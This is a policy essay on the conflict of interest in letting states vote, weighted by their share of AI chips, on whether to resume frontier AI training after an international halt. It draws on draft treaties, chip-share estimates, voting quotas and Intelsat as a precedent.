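# Conflict of interest when compute-rich states vote on resuming AI training

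## What would a vote to resume AI training decide, and where is the conflict of interest?

A vote to resume AI training would decide whether the development of more powerful artificial intelligence may restart after states have agreed to stop it. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have drafted one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI training above a set amount of computation, and longer drafts have followed. These proposals respond to the fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work, before anyone knows how to control it.

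Governments have so far only talked. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Earlier that month, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). A halt would go further, because it is an international agreement that forbids AI training runs above a set amount of computation.

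Drafters of agreements to halt AI training have focused mostly on how to stop it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that how to end a halt has received little attention, and that some people see the lack of consensus about this as a barrier to having any halt at all. Somebody would have to decide when the danger had passed. One option is a compute-weighted vote, in which each state's votes are proportional to its share of the world's AI chips. This would create a conflict of interest, because the states best placed to train the next generation of AI would also decide whether anyone may train it.

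### What a halt would stop

Modern AI systems learn from examples. A developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. In a training run, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the network gets good at predicting text or completing tasks. Programmers don't code the resulting abilities by hand, and no one can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before training it. But a developer can state the size of the run in advance, as the total number of arithmetic operations it will take, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

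Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most treaty proposals would regulate AI by this count. The count is a proxy for risk, because systems that took more computation to train tend to be more capable, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Some researchers distrust the proxy because the link is an observed regularity. It is practical to use because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and their supply runs through a few companies. The *Summary* of a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, points out that Nvidia designs most of these chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Inspectors can count chips and find the buildings that house them much more easily than they could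 keep track of ideas.

The computing power of these chips is called compute, and the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. It would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, because many of them already exceed the main limit and anyone can download some of them. A run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the proposed ceiling was already somewhat below the frontier when MIRI published the draft that November.

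To support the first rule, a second would require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, to be in a facility open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^24 would take a hundred weeks, or nearly two years, so an illegal run on a small hidden cluster would be possible in principle but very slow.

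Under the draft, people could still use existing AI systems, and firms could train small ones. The draft also leaves room for exceptions in areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, where training could exceed the main limit under supervision. Besides large runs, it would restrict research into better training methods, because the computation required to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that pace continued for five years, a run just under an unchanged limit would match one that needed about 240 times as much computation at the start.

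The proposals disagree widely about where to set the limit. In the comparison by Scholefield and colleagues, the lowest threshold is 10^21 FLOP, from Miotti and Wasil, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25, ten thousand times as much. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet at least once a year to review the number. A vote to resume training could either lift the halt or raise its limit to allow larger runs. Finke expects a series of gradual increases. Large enough increases would end the halt even if nobody ever voted to end it.

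### Two ways to get the vote wrong

States could resume AI training too early or too late. Let *B* be the world's expected benefit from resuming now instead of waiting, *p* the probability of catastrophe that resuming adds, and *H* the harm to the world if the catastrophe happens. Resuming is premature while the expected harm, *pH*, is greater than *B*, and delay is needless once *B* is greater than *pH*. Safety research during the halt should lower *p*, which is much of the reason for having a halt.

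Resuming too early is harder to repair than waiting too long, because states can correct an overlong delay at the next vote, but there may be no next vote if they lose control of what they build. That is a reason to favour delay, though it doesn't settle how strongly. Waiting deprives people of whatever medicines and income better AI would have brought them, and it also carries a safety risk, since some developers may evade a halt. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building it themselves. In that position, someone who cared only about safety could vote to resume.

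The comparison so far has been between benefits and harms to the world as a whole. A government will weigh the share of the benefit that goes to its own companies, army and citizens against the share of the harm that falls on them. For that government, the benefit may start to outweigh the harm earlier or later than it does for the world.

That gap can create a conflict of interest, in which a voter's own gain could pull its judgement away from the question the vote is meant to settle. For example, a town council might have to decide when to reopen a beach after a sewage leak. The council must judge whether the water is safe, but one councillor owns the seafront hotel and loses bookings every week the beach stays closed. She may be honest, and she may be right that the water is clean, but she still has a conflict because her colleagues can't tell how much of her confidence comes from the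 water samples and how much from the lost bookings. She also has a reason to be careful that they lack, since the swimmers who fall ill will be her guests. A councillor who owns the indoor pool across town has the opposite conflict, because the closure brings in customers.

### How the published drafts would end a halt

Scher and colleagues would give the decision to an Executive Council founded by the United States and China. The Council could admit other members later. It could adopt a change only by consensus, so any member could block one. A technical body would propose adjustments to the training limits. Its director could impose urgent adjustments for thirty days if inaction would be a security risk, but extending them would require the Council's approval. Each Council member could veto the technical body's actions. Amending the agreement, which has no end date, would also require consensus.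 The Council would hold a review conference every three years and invite all parties. Parties outside the Council could recommend amendments at any time, and the Council would have to consider them but could decline to adopt them.

A state could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests in jeopardy. During those months it would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters, and afterwards it would still face sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes if evidence pointed to work on superintelligence. On paper, then, a state that lost the vote could not easily resume training by leaving. It is less clear how anyone would hold the United States or China to those terms. MIRI's researchers themselves note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

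They count the consensus rule as a protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it works only if the pressure falls on one member and not the other. If both governments want larger training runs, they can easily reach consensus, and no other state has a vote to stop them. Rivalry may make this less likely, because each government would also have to believe that it would not fall behind after the restart.

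As to what the Council should look for before it agrees, Scher and colleagues are openly tentative. They suggest that conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

- a strong research field in alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) with years of demonstrated success;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls against misuse and proliferation;
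- a single development project under global monitoring that proceeds with due caution.

Leaders might add unemployment or the concentration of power to the list, but these suggestions appear only in the explanatory text. The articles on revision and duration contain no test that the Council must apply, so its two members could raise the limit on any grounds they both accepted.

Finke defines a relaxation condition as a test that must be passed before the limit goes up, and a termination condition as the special case that ends the agreement for good. Finke searched a set of existing treaties for models, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 through the main nuclear and biological weapons agreements to the Paris Agreement on climate. None of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover how a single state may leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Negotiators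 who wanted to write down when a halt on AI has served its purpose would therefore have little to copy.

Finke then rates seven options on four qualities. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real level of risk. Verifiability is how plainly everyone can see that the condition holds. The other two are how much sovereignty the condition leaves to the states that sign and how much precedent it has. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

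| Condition for loosening the limit (Finke's ratings) | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
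| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Leave the condition for later | n/a | High | n/a | Medium |

Preparedness here covers both safety research and society's readiness for things like cyberattacks and job losses. It is the only option rated high for accuracy, but it is harder to verify than a date. That difficulty creates the conflict of interest. No instrument can measure the risk, so voters must use judgement, which can be biased by what they stand to gain. Handing the question to a council of experts helps only in part, because the signatories would still choose the experts and the question to put to them, and a government that disagreed with the answer might see it as a loss of sovereignty.

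Interested parties could also try to influence whether the condition for resuming is met. Finke expects organisations with money in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting whatever test the agreement contains, whether or not the risk has gone down. Others might spend resources to keep the halt in place after AI has become safe to develop. If the test were a run of years without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage an incident. Conflicts of interest could therefore end the halt too early or too late, and the second possibility is easy to forget when discussing only states that own a lot of chips.

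Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. In that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose relaxation conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic upheaval in society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Individual states could withdraw on four months' notice, compared with twelve in MIRI's draft. Four months is roughly how long the fastest builder so far took to complete a frontier data centre. If the voters cannot agree, MIRI's halt therefore continues, while Finke's expires unless the parties extend it.

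Finke would leave the final decision to the signatories, reasoning that some will fear AI more than others and that requiring them to agree guards against conditions that are too lax or too strict. Finke assumes the signatories are the NATO members and China, and unanimity among them may be unachievable. As a fallback, Finke suggests naming a subset of signatories whose agreement would be enough, but which states would belong to it remains open. If negotiators chose them by how many chips they have, the result would come close to a compute-weighted vote.

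The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, is much shorter and has reached a much larger public. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Scher and colleagues put the later total in the tens of thousands.

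Neither MIRI's suggestions nor Finke's options include anything like the statement's condition about public buy-in. A government can vote to resume training when most of its citizens oppose it, and a weighted vote can pass despite objections from states where most of the world's people live. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent favoured the unregulated status quo. The poll is evidence about only one country. The statement does not specify whose buy-in counts or who would certify that scientists had reached a consensus.

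### Votes counted in chips

No published draft appears to weight votes by chips alone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does nearly the opposite. It gives one vote each to the fifteen members of a council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members that the parties elect for geographical balance. A simple majority may change the training limits, but an amendment to the treaty fails if a single party objects. With everyone present, eight members could therefore raise the limit a long way, even if they had hardly any chips between them, but no majority could repeal the ban itself.

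The compute-weighted vote is thus hypothetical, but it resembles existing and proposed rules. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists weighted votes, special majorities and permanent seats among the ways organisations can recognise that their members are unequal. MIRI's two-member Council does this more bluntly. Scher and colleagues explain that decision-making power in their draft "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities", by which they mean that no agreement works without the United States and China. Another proposal, for a joint international project to build human-level AI, would allocate votes according to each member's equity. A negotiator who combined these ideas with a register of chips, which a halt would need anyway for inspections, would have a nearly complete design for a compute-weighted vote.

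When votes are weighted by compute, a proposal passes if the states in favour hold a large enough share of the world's AI compute to meet the quota, the share of votes a proposal needs. A state with 60 per cent of the world's AI chips, counting those of its companies, could lift the halt alone if the quota were just over half. If the quota were 70 per cent, it would need partners that hold another 10 per cent. The other states could not lift the halt without it under either quota, so the higher quota removes its power to resume training alone but not its power to block resumption.

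The objection to the rule concerns the first of those powers. AI chips are probably worth more to their owners once the largest training runs are legal again, so the states with the most votes may also gain the most from resuming. They could then vote to resume while the risk to the world was still too high, and states with few chips would share the danger without enough votes to block the decision.

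The counterargument is that the same compute gives compute-rich states the strongest reason to be sure before they vote, because the systems they can train could do the most harm, to themselves as well as to everyone else. A government with little compute could not cause such a disaster, so it might take the question more lightly.

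## Who would hold the votes if they were counted in chips, and why count them that way?

On most recent estimates, the United States would hold roughly three-quarters of the votes and China about a tenth. The research group Epoch AI tracks AI chips through customs records and adds those that China makes for itself. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and about 18 per cent in all other countries combined.

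The American share has been rising. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from the same analysis that the United States took 78 per cent of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, predicted that the country would have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026). He was describing a strategic contest with China, so the number may be partly a boast, but the supply of chips also suggests that the American share will grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

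### Why the estimates differ

China's share nearly doubles if every chip counts equally, regardless of speed. 何 puts China's share at about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their performance, because Chinese buyers depend more on weaker models and American export controls keep out many of the best ones. These figures imply that the average AI chip in China has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere (10/18 divided by 90/82 is 0.51). A rule of one chip, one vote would reward governments for buying large numbers of slow chips, which is a good reason to count in H100-equivalents instead.

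It is harder to decide whose chips they are. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a customer in China. According to Epoch AI, US export controls generally permit this. Malaysia could claim the votes by location, the United States by ownership and China by use.

The customs figures above go by location, as does an older count of large chip clusters that Epoch AI made in May 2025. That count gave the United States about three-quarters of total performance and China 15 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the count, warns that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many clusters are available through the cloud.

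Counting chips by owner would raise the United States' share of the vote a little and cut China's a lot. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Other American owners, such as xAI, would add to that. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, according to the dataset that accompanies Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

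China would have a larger share of the votes if they were based on the chips each state can access. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts rented cloud capacity and smuggled chips as well as legal purchases and domestic production, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million, with a range of 9 to 24 per cent.

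Smuggling probably explains part of the gap between China's 5 per cent by ownership and its 10 per cent by location. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, though the number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. Epoch AI says the method for estimating Chinese ownership does not explicitly model these chips. If it missed all of them, adding them back would raise China's ownership share to about 8 per cent, but a government would have to admit to having smuggled chips before it could claim votes for them. Customs records are also incomplete. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

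Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gives the estimate least favourable to the United States, with 46 per cent of computing power for the United States and 21 per cent for China. His broader count includes hardware that can't take part in a frontier training run. Such hardware has little bearing on whether those runs are safe, so the count is a weak basis for votes on AI training. A Chinese negotiator would still have an obvious reason to propose it, because it gives the United States only about twice as much computing power as China, compared with seven times as much by location and about fourteen times by ownership. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one.

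For a halt, location is probably the best of these measures, because a government can inspect data centres on its territory or cut off their power. A count by location would also shift as companies build abroad. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If American companies built more of it in allied countries, a count by location would move votes from the United States to those allies, while a count by ownership would barely change.

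### What the shares mean under different quotas

Suppose a state has a share *s* of the votes, and a proposal to resume training needs a share *q*, the quota, to pass. The state can pass the proposal alone if *s* is at least *q*, and it can block the proposal if the other states' combined share, 1 − *s*, is less than *q*. With a quota of two-thirds, a state needs two-thirds of the votes to pass the proposal alone but only slightly more than one-third to block it. The International Monetary Fund uses a quota of 85 per cent for its most important decisions, and at that level any state with more than 15 per cent of the votes has a veto.

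| How the votes are counted | US share | China's share | Quota: more than half | Two-thirds | Three-quarters | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By location, compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | US passes alone | US passes alone | US can only block | US can only block |
| By location, if shares matched early 2026 | 78% | About 10% | US passes alone | US passes alone | US passes alone | US can only block |
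| By location, large clusters in May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | US passes alone | US passes alone | Too close to call | US can only block; China is on the edge of a veto |
| By ownership, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | US passes alone | US passes alone | US can block and may pass alone | US can block |
| Wu's broader count | 46% | 21% | Neither can pass or block alone | US can only block | US can only block | US and China can each block |

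On Epoch's main estimate, the United States could lift the halt by itself under either of the two lower quotas. The other states, with 28 per cent of the votes, could not change the result. With a quota of three-quarters, the United States would need another 3 per cent of the votes, which one friendly government with a few large data centres could supply. If purchases continued at the pace of early 2026, it would eventually reach three-quarters alone. A quota that constrained the United States at signing could therefore stop constraining it a few years later, unless the states froze the weights or tied the quota to the largest share.

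With an 85 per cent quota, the United States would need another 13 per cent of the votes. China's 10 per cent would not be enough, so the two largest powers could not resume training without a third state. The United States could also reach the quota without China if nearly all the other states joined it. The unit of measurement, which may look like a technical detail, determines whether China has a veto. China has one with 18 per cent of chips but not with 10 per cent of performance. ChinaTalk's central estimate of access would leave it just short of a veto, and the estimate's range covers both possibilities.

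The politics would be very different on Wu's figures. No state could lift the halt alone under any of these quotas, but with a two-thirds quota, the United States and China would together hold 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to resume training over everyone else's objections.

These results assume that the halt continues until a vote lifts it. If it instead expired unless the parties voted to extend it, as Finke proposes, a state with enough votes to block an extension could end the halt by withholding them. The United States could do this on every count in the table if an extension needed 85 per cent of the votes. A higher quota would make a premature resumption easier, because fewer votes would be needed to block an extension.

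### The case for weighting votes by compute

The best reason to give one government so much power is that a halt would be nearly useless without that government. If the United States refused to join, the agreement would leave nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute unrestricted, whereas a refusal by a country with no large data centres would change almost nothing, at least until someone built one there.

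An American president would probably not sign an agreement that gave every state an equal vote. More than 190 governments would decide how long American companies had to hold back from their most valuable projects, and most of those governments would lose very little by voting to continue the halt. They might get the answer right, but the president would have no assurance of it. Even if one president signed, a successor might withdraw, as states have left other bodies after losing votes. MIRI's draft deals with this by requiring consensus between the United States and China. Weighted votes would offer similar reassurance while giving other states at least some say.

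The same reasoning applies to whether a state complies after joining. A government that loses a vote will compare what it would get by complying with what it could get by defying the result. It has little to gain from defiance if the voting rule roughly matches what each state could achieve outside the agreement. But if small states can regularly outvote the only states able to train frontier AI, the outvoted states will be tempted to resume training on their own. Everyone would then face the risks of a resumption without the inspections that an agreed one could keep in place.

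Allocating votes by chip count could also make inspections easier. Under a halt, governments have a reason to hide chips, because nobody can supervise a hidden cluster. If only declared chips earn votes, governments have slightly more reason to declare them. The incentive is weak for a government planning a secret training run, and it also lets states gain influence by buying chips. Fixing the voting weights on a set date would limit the buying, but then states would gain no votes by declaring chips they acquired later.

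Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, offer a way to weigh these advantages against the costs. They distinguish decision costs, the time and bargaining needed to assemble enough votes, from exploitation costs, the harm a decision does to states that were outvoted. A higher quota raises decision costs because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs because fewer states can be outvoted. The best quota minimizes the sum of the two.

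Weighting votes by chips makes decisions easier to reach, because a proposer has to persuade only a few governments. It also protects states with many chips from exploitation by a large number of states with few, but it leaves the states with few chips exposed to a premature resumption. A high quota makes decisions harder to reach, and the main harm from that is needless delay. Because delay is usually easier to repair than a premature resumption, the trade-off favours a quota well above a simple majority.

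A supporter of weighted votes could accept a high quota and still object that it leaves the United States exposed to a halt that never ends. The United States is more likely to worry about that than about a resumption it doesn't want, which its veto would block. Only enough votes to lift the halt, or a practical way to leave the agreement, would protect it. This is the strongest argument for letting the largest state decide alone, but it doesn't justify going that far. A government that expects to persuade a few allies whenever its case is good can accept a quota slightly above its own share of the votes, and it has its own reasons to want a halt.

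Chips are also an incomplete measure of a state's power to wreck or enforce a halt. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have few votes in a count of chips, but the world's supply depends on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, so either state has more of that power than many countries with larger data centres. If votes are meant to reflect that power, both deserve more votes than a chip count would give them.

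### Intelsat and a proposal modelled on it

Governments have weighted votes by investment before when sharing a strategic technology. In 1964 the United States and its partners set up Intelsat to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Under the interim agreement, Comsat, the company that represented the United States, started with 61 per cent of the votes, and its share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent as new members joined. Comsat could therefore win ordinary votes alone, but on a list of important matters it needed partners, because the votes in favour had to exceed its own by at least 12.5 percentage points.

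The permanent agreement, which governments signed in 1971, tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped any one member at 40 per cent of the votes. Substantive decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, whatever their shares. By accepting these terms, the United States gave up the control it had when it joined.

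This gives the participation argument some support, but Intelsat operated under easier conditions. American influence in Intelsat fell as other countries used the satellites more, whereas the American share of AI compute is rising. Giving the United States a large share of the votes also didn't attract its main rival, the Soviet Union, which stayed out for decades and led a separate network, Intersputnik, in which each member had one vote. And Intelsat had years to rebalance its votes, while a single mistaken vote to resume AI training could cause harm that later changes to the votes couldn't undo.

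Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes Intelsat as its preferred model. It is a work-in-progress note, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The members of "Intelsat for AGI" would build AGI together and ban frontier training runs outside the project. Training would continue inside the project, but the author wants it to be able to pause, even for a few months at a time. After any pause, the members would have to decide when to restart.

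The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Votes would follow equity. The United States would get 52 per cent and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10 per cent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The American majority is meant to make the plan feasible, since the likely alternative is American domination without partners. It is still much smaller than the share the United States would have if votes were counted in chips.

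Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Together, the founders would have 67 per cent of the votes, barely enough. If one disagreed, the United States would probably need votes from outside the group.

Restarting training is not on the list of major decisions. The main proposal's list covers what values and rules to give the AI, when to deploy it and when to release its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The longer list in the draft treaty adds matters such as enforcement, treaty amendments and which company does the work, but not when to train. On a plain reading, the United States could restart a paused training run with its own 52 per cent of the vote. But the draft requires a two-thirds vote to adopt a responsible scaling policy,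 a set of safety rules for developing more capable systems. Other states would have more say if that policy included conditions for restarting, or if the members wrote the pause into the treaty itself.

The two-thirds rule may also be weaker than it looks. Companies could buy some of the 23 per cent on sale, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52/77 of the remaining votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The requirement for six founders would then be the only check on the United States, and the draft treaty omits that requirement.

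Other founders would also have a physical check. The project would put half of its computing power outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The proposal includes these measures in case the United States tries to seize the project after it has built AGI. A founder that lost a vote on restarting might also be able to use the switches to shut the machines down anyway, though the proposal does not specify whether one founder could do so alone.

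## Do the states with the most chips gain more from ending a halt or from keeping it?

A state whose companies own most of the world's AI compute has something to gain from either ending a halt or keeping it. It would probably profit in the long run from letting those companies train again, which is the assumption behind the objection to allocating votes by chips. But during a halt on training, the companies could still run existing models for paying customers, and the country that was ahead when the halt began would stay ahead while it lasted.

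### The money riding on a yes

Most of the direct gain from ending a halt would go to the five cloud companies that, by Epoch AI's count, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP. Worldwide spending is close to $1 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the build-out takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading it, so they would have little profit left to cover a delay in revenue.

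Chips also lose value quickly. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, new chips can do the same work as today's for 77 per cent of the price after one year (1/1.3) and 46 per cent after three. An owner who leaves a chip idle for a year therefore loses one of its best earning years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that opening an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 per cent of its total value. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so a lost year at that scale would cost about $9.5 billion. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that every chip stands idle.

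Better models can bring in more revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and was reportedly near $45 billion by May, as demand surged for models that write code and carry out tasks by themselves. Governments would collect some of that growth in tax, though they might not collect much at first from companies that spend most of their operating profits on data centres.

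The US government might also become a part-owner of leading AI companies. 周 (2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that Treasury Secretary Bessent has pushed these companies to discuss putting about 5 per cent of their equity into a vehicle the government would choose. If they transferred the equity, the US, which would have the most votes on resuming training, would hold shares in the companies asking to resume.

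The stock market gives many more people an interest in the result, including anyone whose pension fund holds the big technology companies. Investors already watch what governments intend. 赵's *美财长贝森特宣称：美国很快将控制全球80%的算力* describes analysts who took Bessent's prediction of an 80 per cent American share of computing power as a state endorsement of chipmakers such as Nvidia and of the cloud companies' spending. Shares in these companies would presumably fall on the day governments agreed to a halt. By the time of a vote to resume, the loss would be in the past and some of the angriest investors would have sold. A yes vote would then offer shareholders a windfall, and a government facing an election might find its timing hard to ignore.

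### What a halt would leave running

OpenAI provides the best evidence of how much of this depends on training, because it has disclosed more than its competitors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development, and most of that share was used for research and experiments rather than the final training runs that produce new models.

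Those figures allow a rough estimate of the share of the world's AI compute that goes to research and training. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Companies had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The five developers therefore used some 38 per cent of working AI compute. If all of them divided it as OpenAI did, research and training took about 19 per cent of the world's working total. If installation were slower and only 12 million were running, the share would be nearer 26 per cent. The true figure is somewhat higher, because smaller developers and Chinese ones also train models. A halt that banned only the largest runs would idle much less. A halt under a draft like MIRI's, which also restricts research into training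 methods, would idle more.

Owners could use many of the idle chips to serve users. In 2026 they would have found customers easily, since the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Increasing the supply by a fifth would bring the price back down, which is bad for the owners but good for everyone who rents chips from them or pays for AI by the task.

The companies that train models and the companies that own the chips may want different things. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud providers. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half still goes to research and development, a halt would let it stop spending about $25 billion a year without worrying that a competitor would overtake it during the pause. The cloud companies would lose that rent unless their contracts obliged OpenAI to keep paying.

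In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). President Trump and his allies dismissed such concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Self-interest may help to explain the executives' position, because a halt would protect the leading developers from anyone who had not yet trained a model as good as theirs, but the executives could still be right about safety. A company that backs a halt because safety research is behind may also later decide, sincerely, that the research has caught up, and its investors would welcome that decision.

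In the first year of a halt, chip owners would lose something, but much less than you would expect from the headline investment figures. The loss would grow after that, because the chips would age and customers would have less reason to spend more each year on models that had stopped improving. More of the industry may also come to depend on frontier training before a halt begins. Epoch AI works through a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. A halt that began then would affect far more of the world's chips than one that began in 2026.

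But even without a halt, chip owners might not have seen all the growth they would blame it for preventing. Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep quadrupling their compute every year once they have absorbed most of the existing supply, unless AI itself transforms the economy.

### Why the leader may prefer a freeze

A government would weigh more than money. Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a source of military and economic power, and *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes them as competing for an advantage that no rival could match. A country would have reason to resume training if it expected to win that advantage, and to keep the halt if it was ahead now but unsure of winning.

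Suppose, leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, that the first of two countries to build superintelligence gets a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. While the halt lasts, the leader's position is worth 60 to it and the runner-up's is worth 20. If *w* is the leader's chance of winning after a restart, the leader's expected gain from resuming is 100*w* − 60, and the runner-up's is 100(1 − *w*) − 20.

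| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's gain from resuming | Runner-up's gain from resuming |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | +30 |
| 70% | +10 | +10 |
| 90% | +30 | −10 |

These values are invented, but they illustrate what the disagreement depends on. If the leader has only a slim advantage, it wants to keep the freeze and the runner-up wants to resume. If the leader is nearly certain to win, their preferences reverse. When the leader's chance of winning is between 60 and 80 per cent, both want to resume, and a consensus rule like MIRI's would not stop them. This range exists only because the prize is worth more than the two frozen positions together (100 against 80). If the prize were worth less than those positions, there would instead be a range in which both preferred to wait.

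The result changes if losing is worse than getting nothing, for example if the loser ends up at −50 because the winner can dictate terms to it. With a 70 per cent chance of victory, the leader now expects 55 from a race (70 minus 15) and 60 from the freeze. The runner-up expects −5 from a race and 20 from the freeze, so both prefer to wait. ChinaTechNews's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". He meant that the United States should race faster, but taken literally, the remark is also a reason for it to accept a freeze that reliably binds China.

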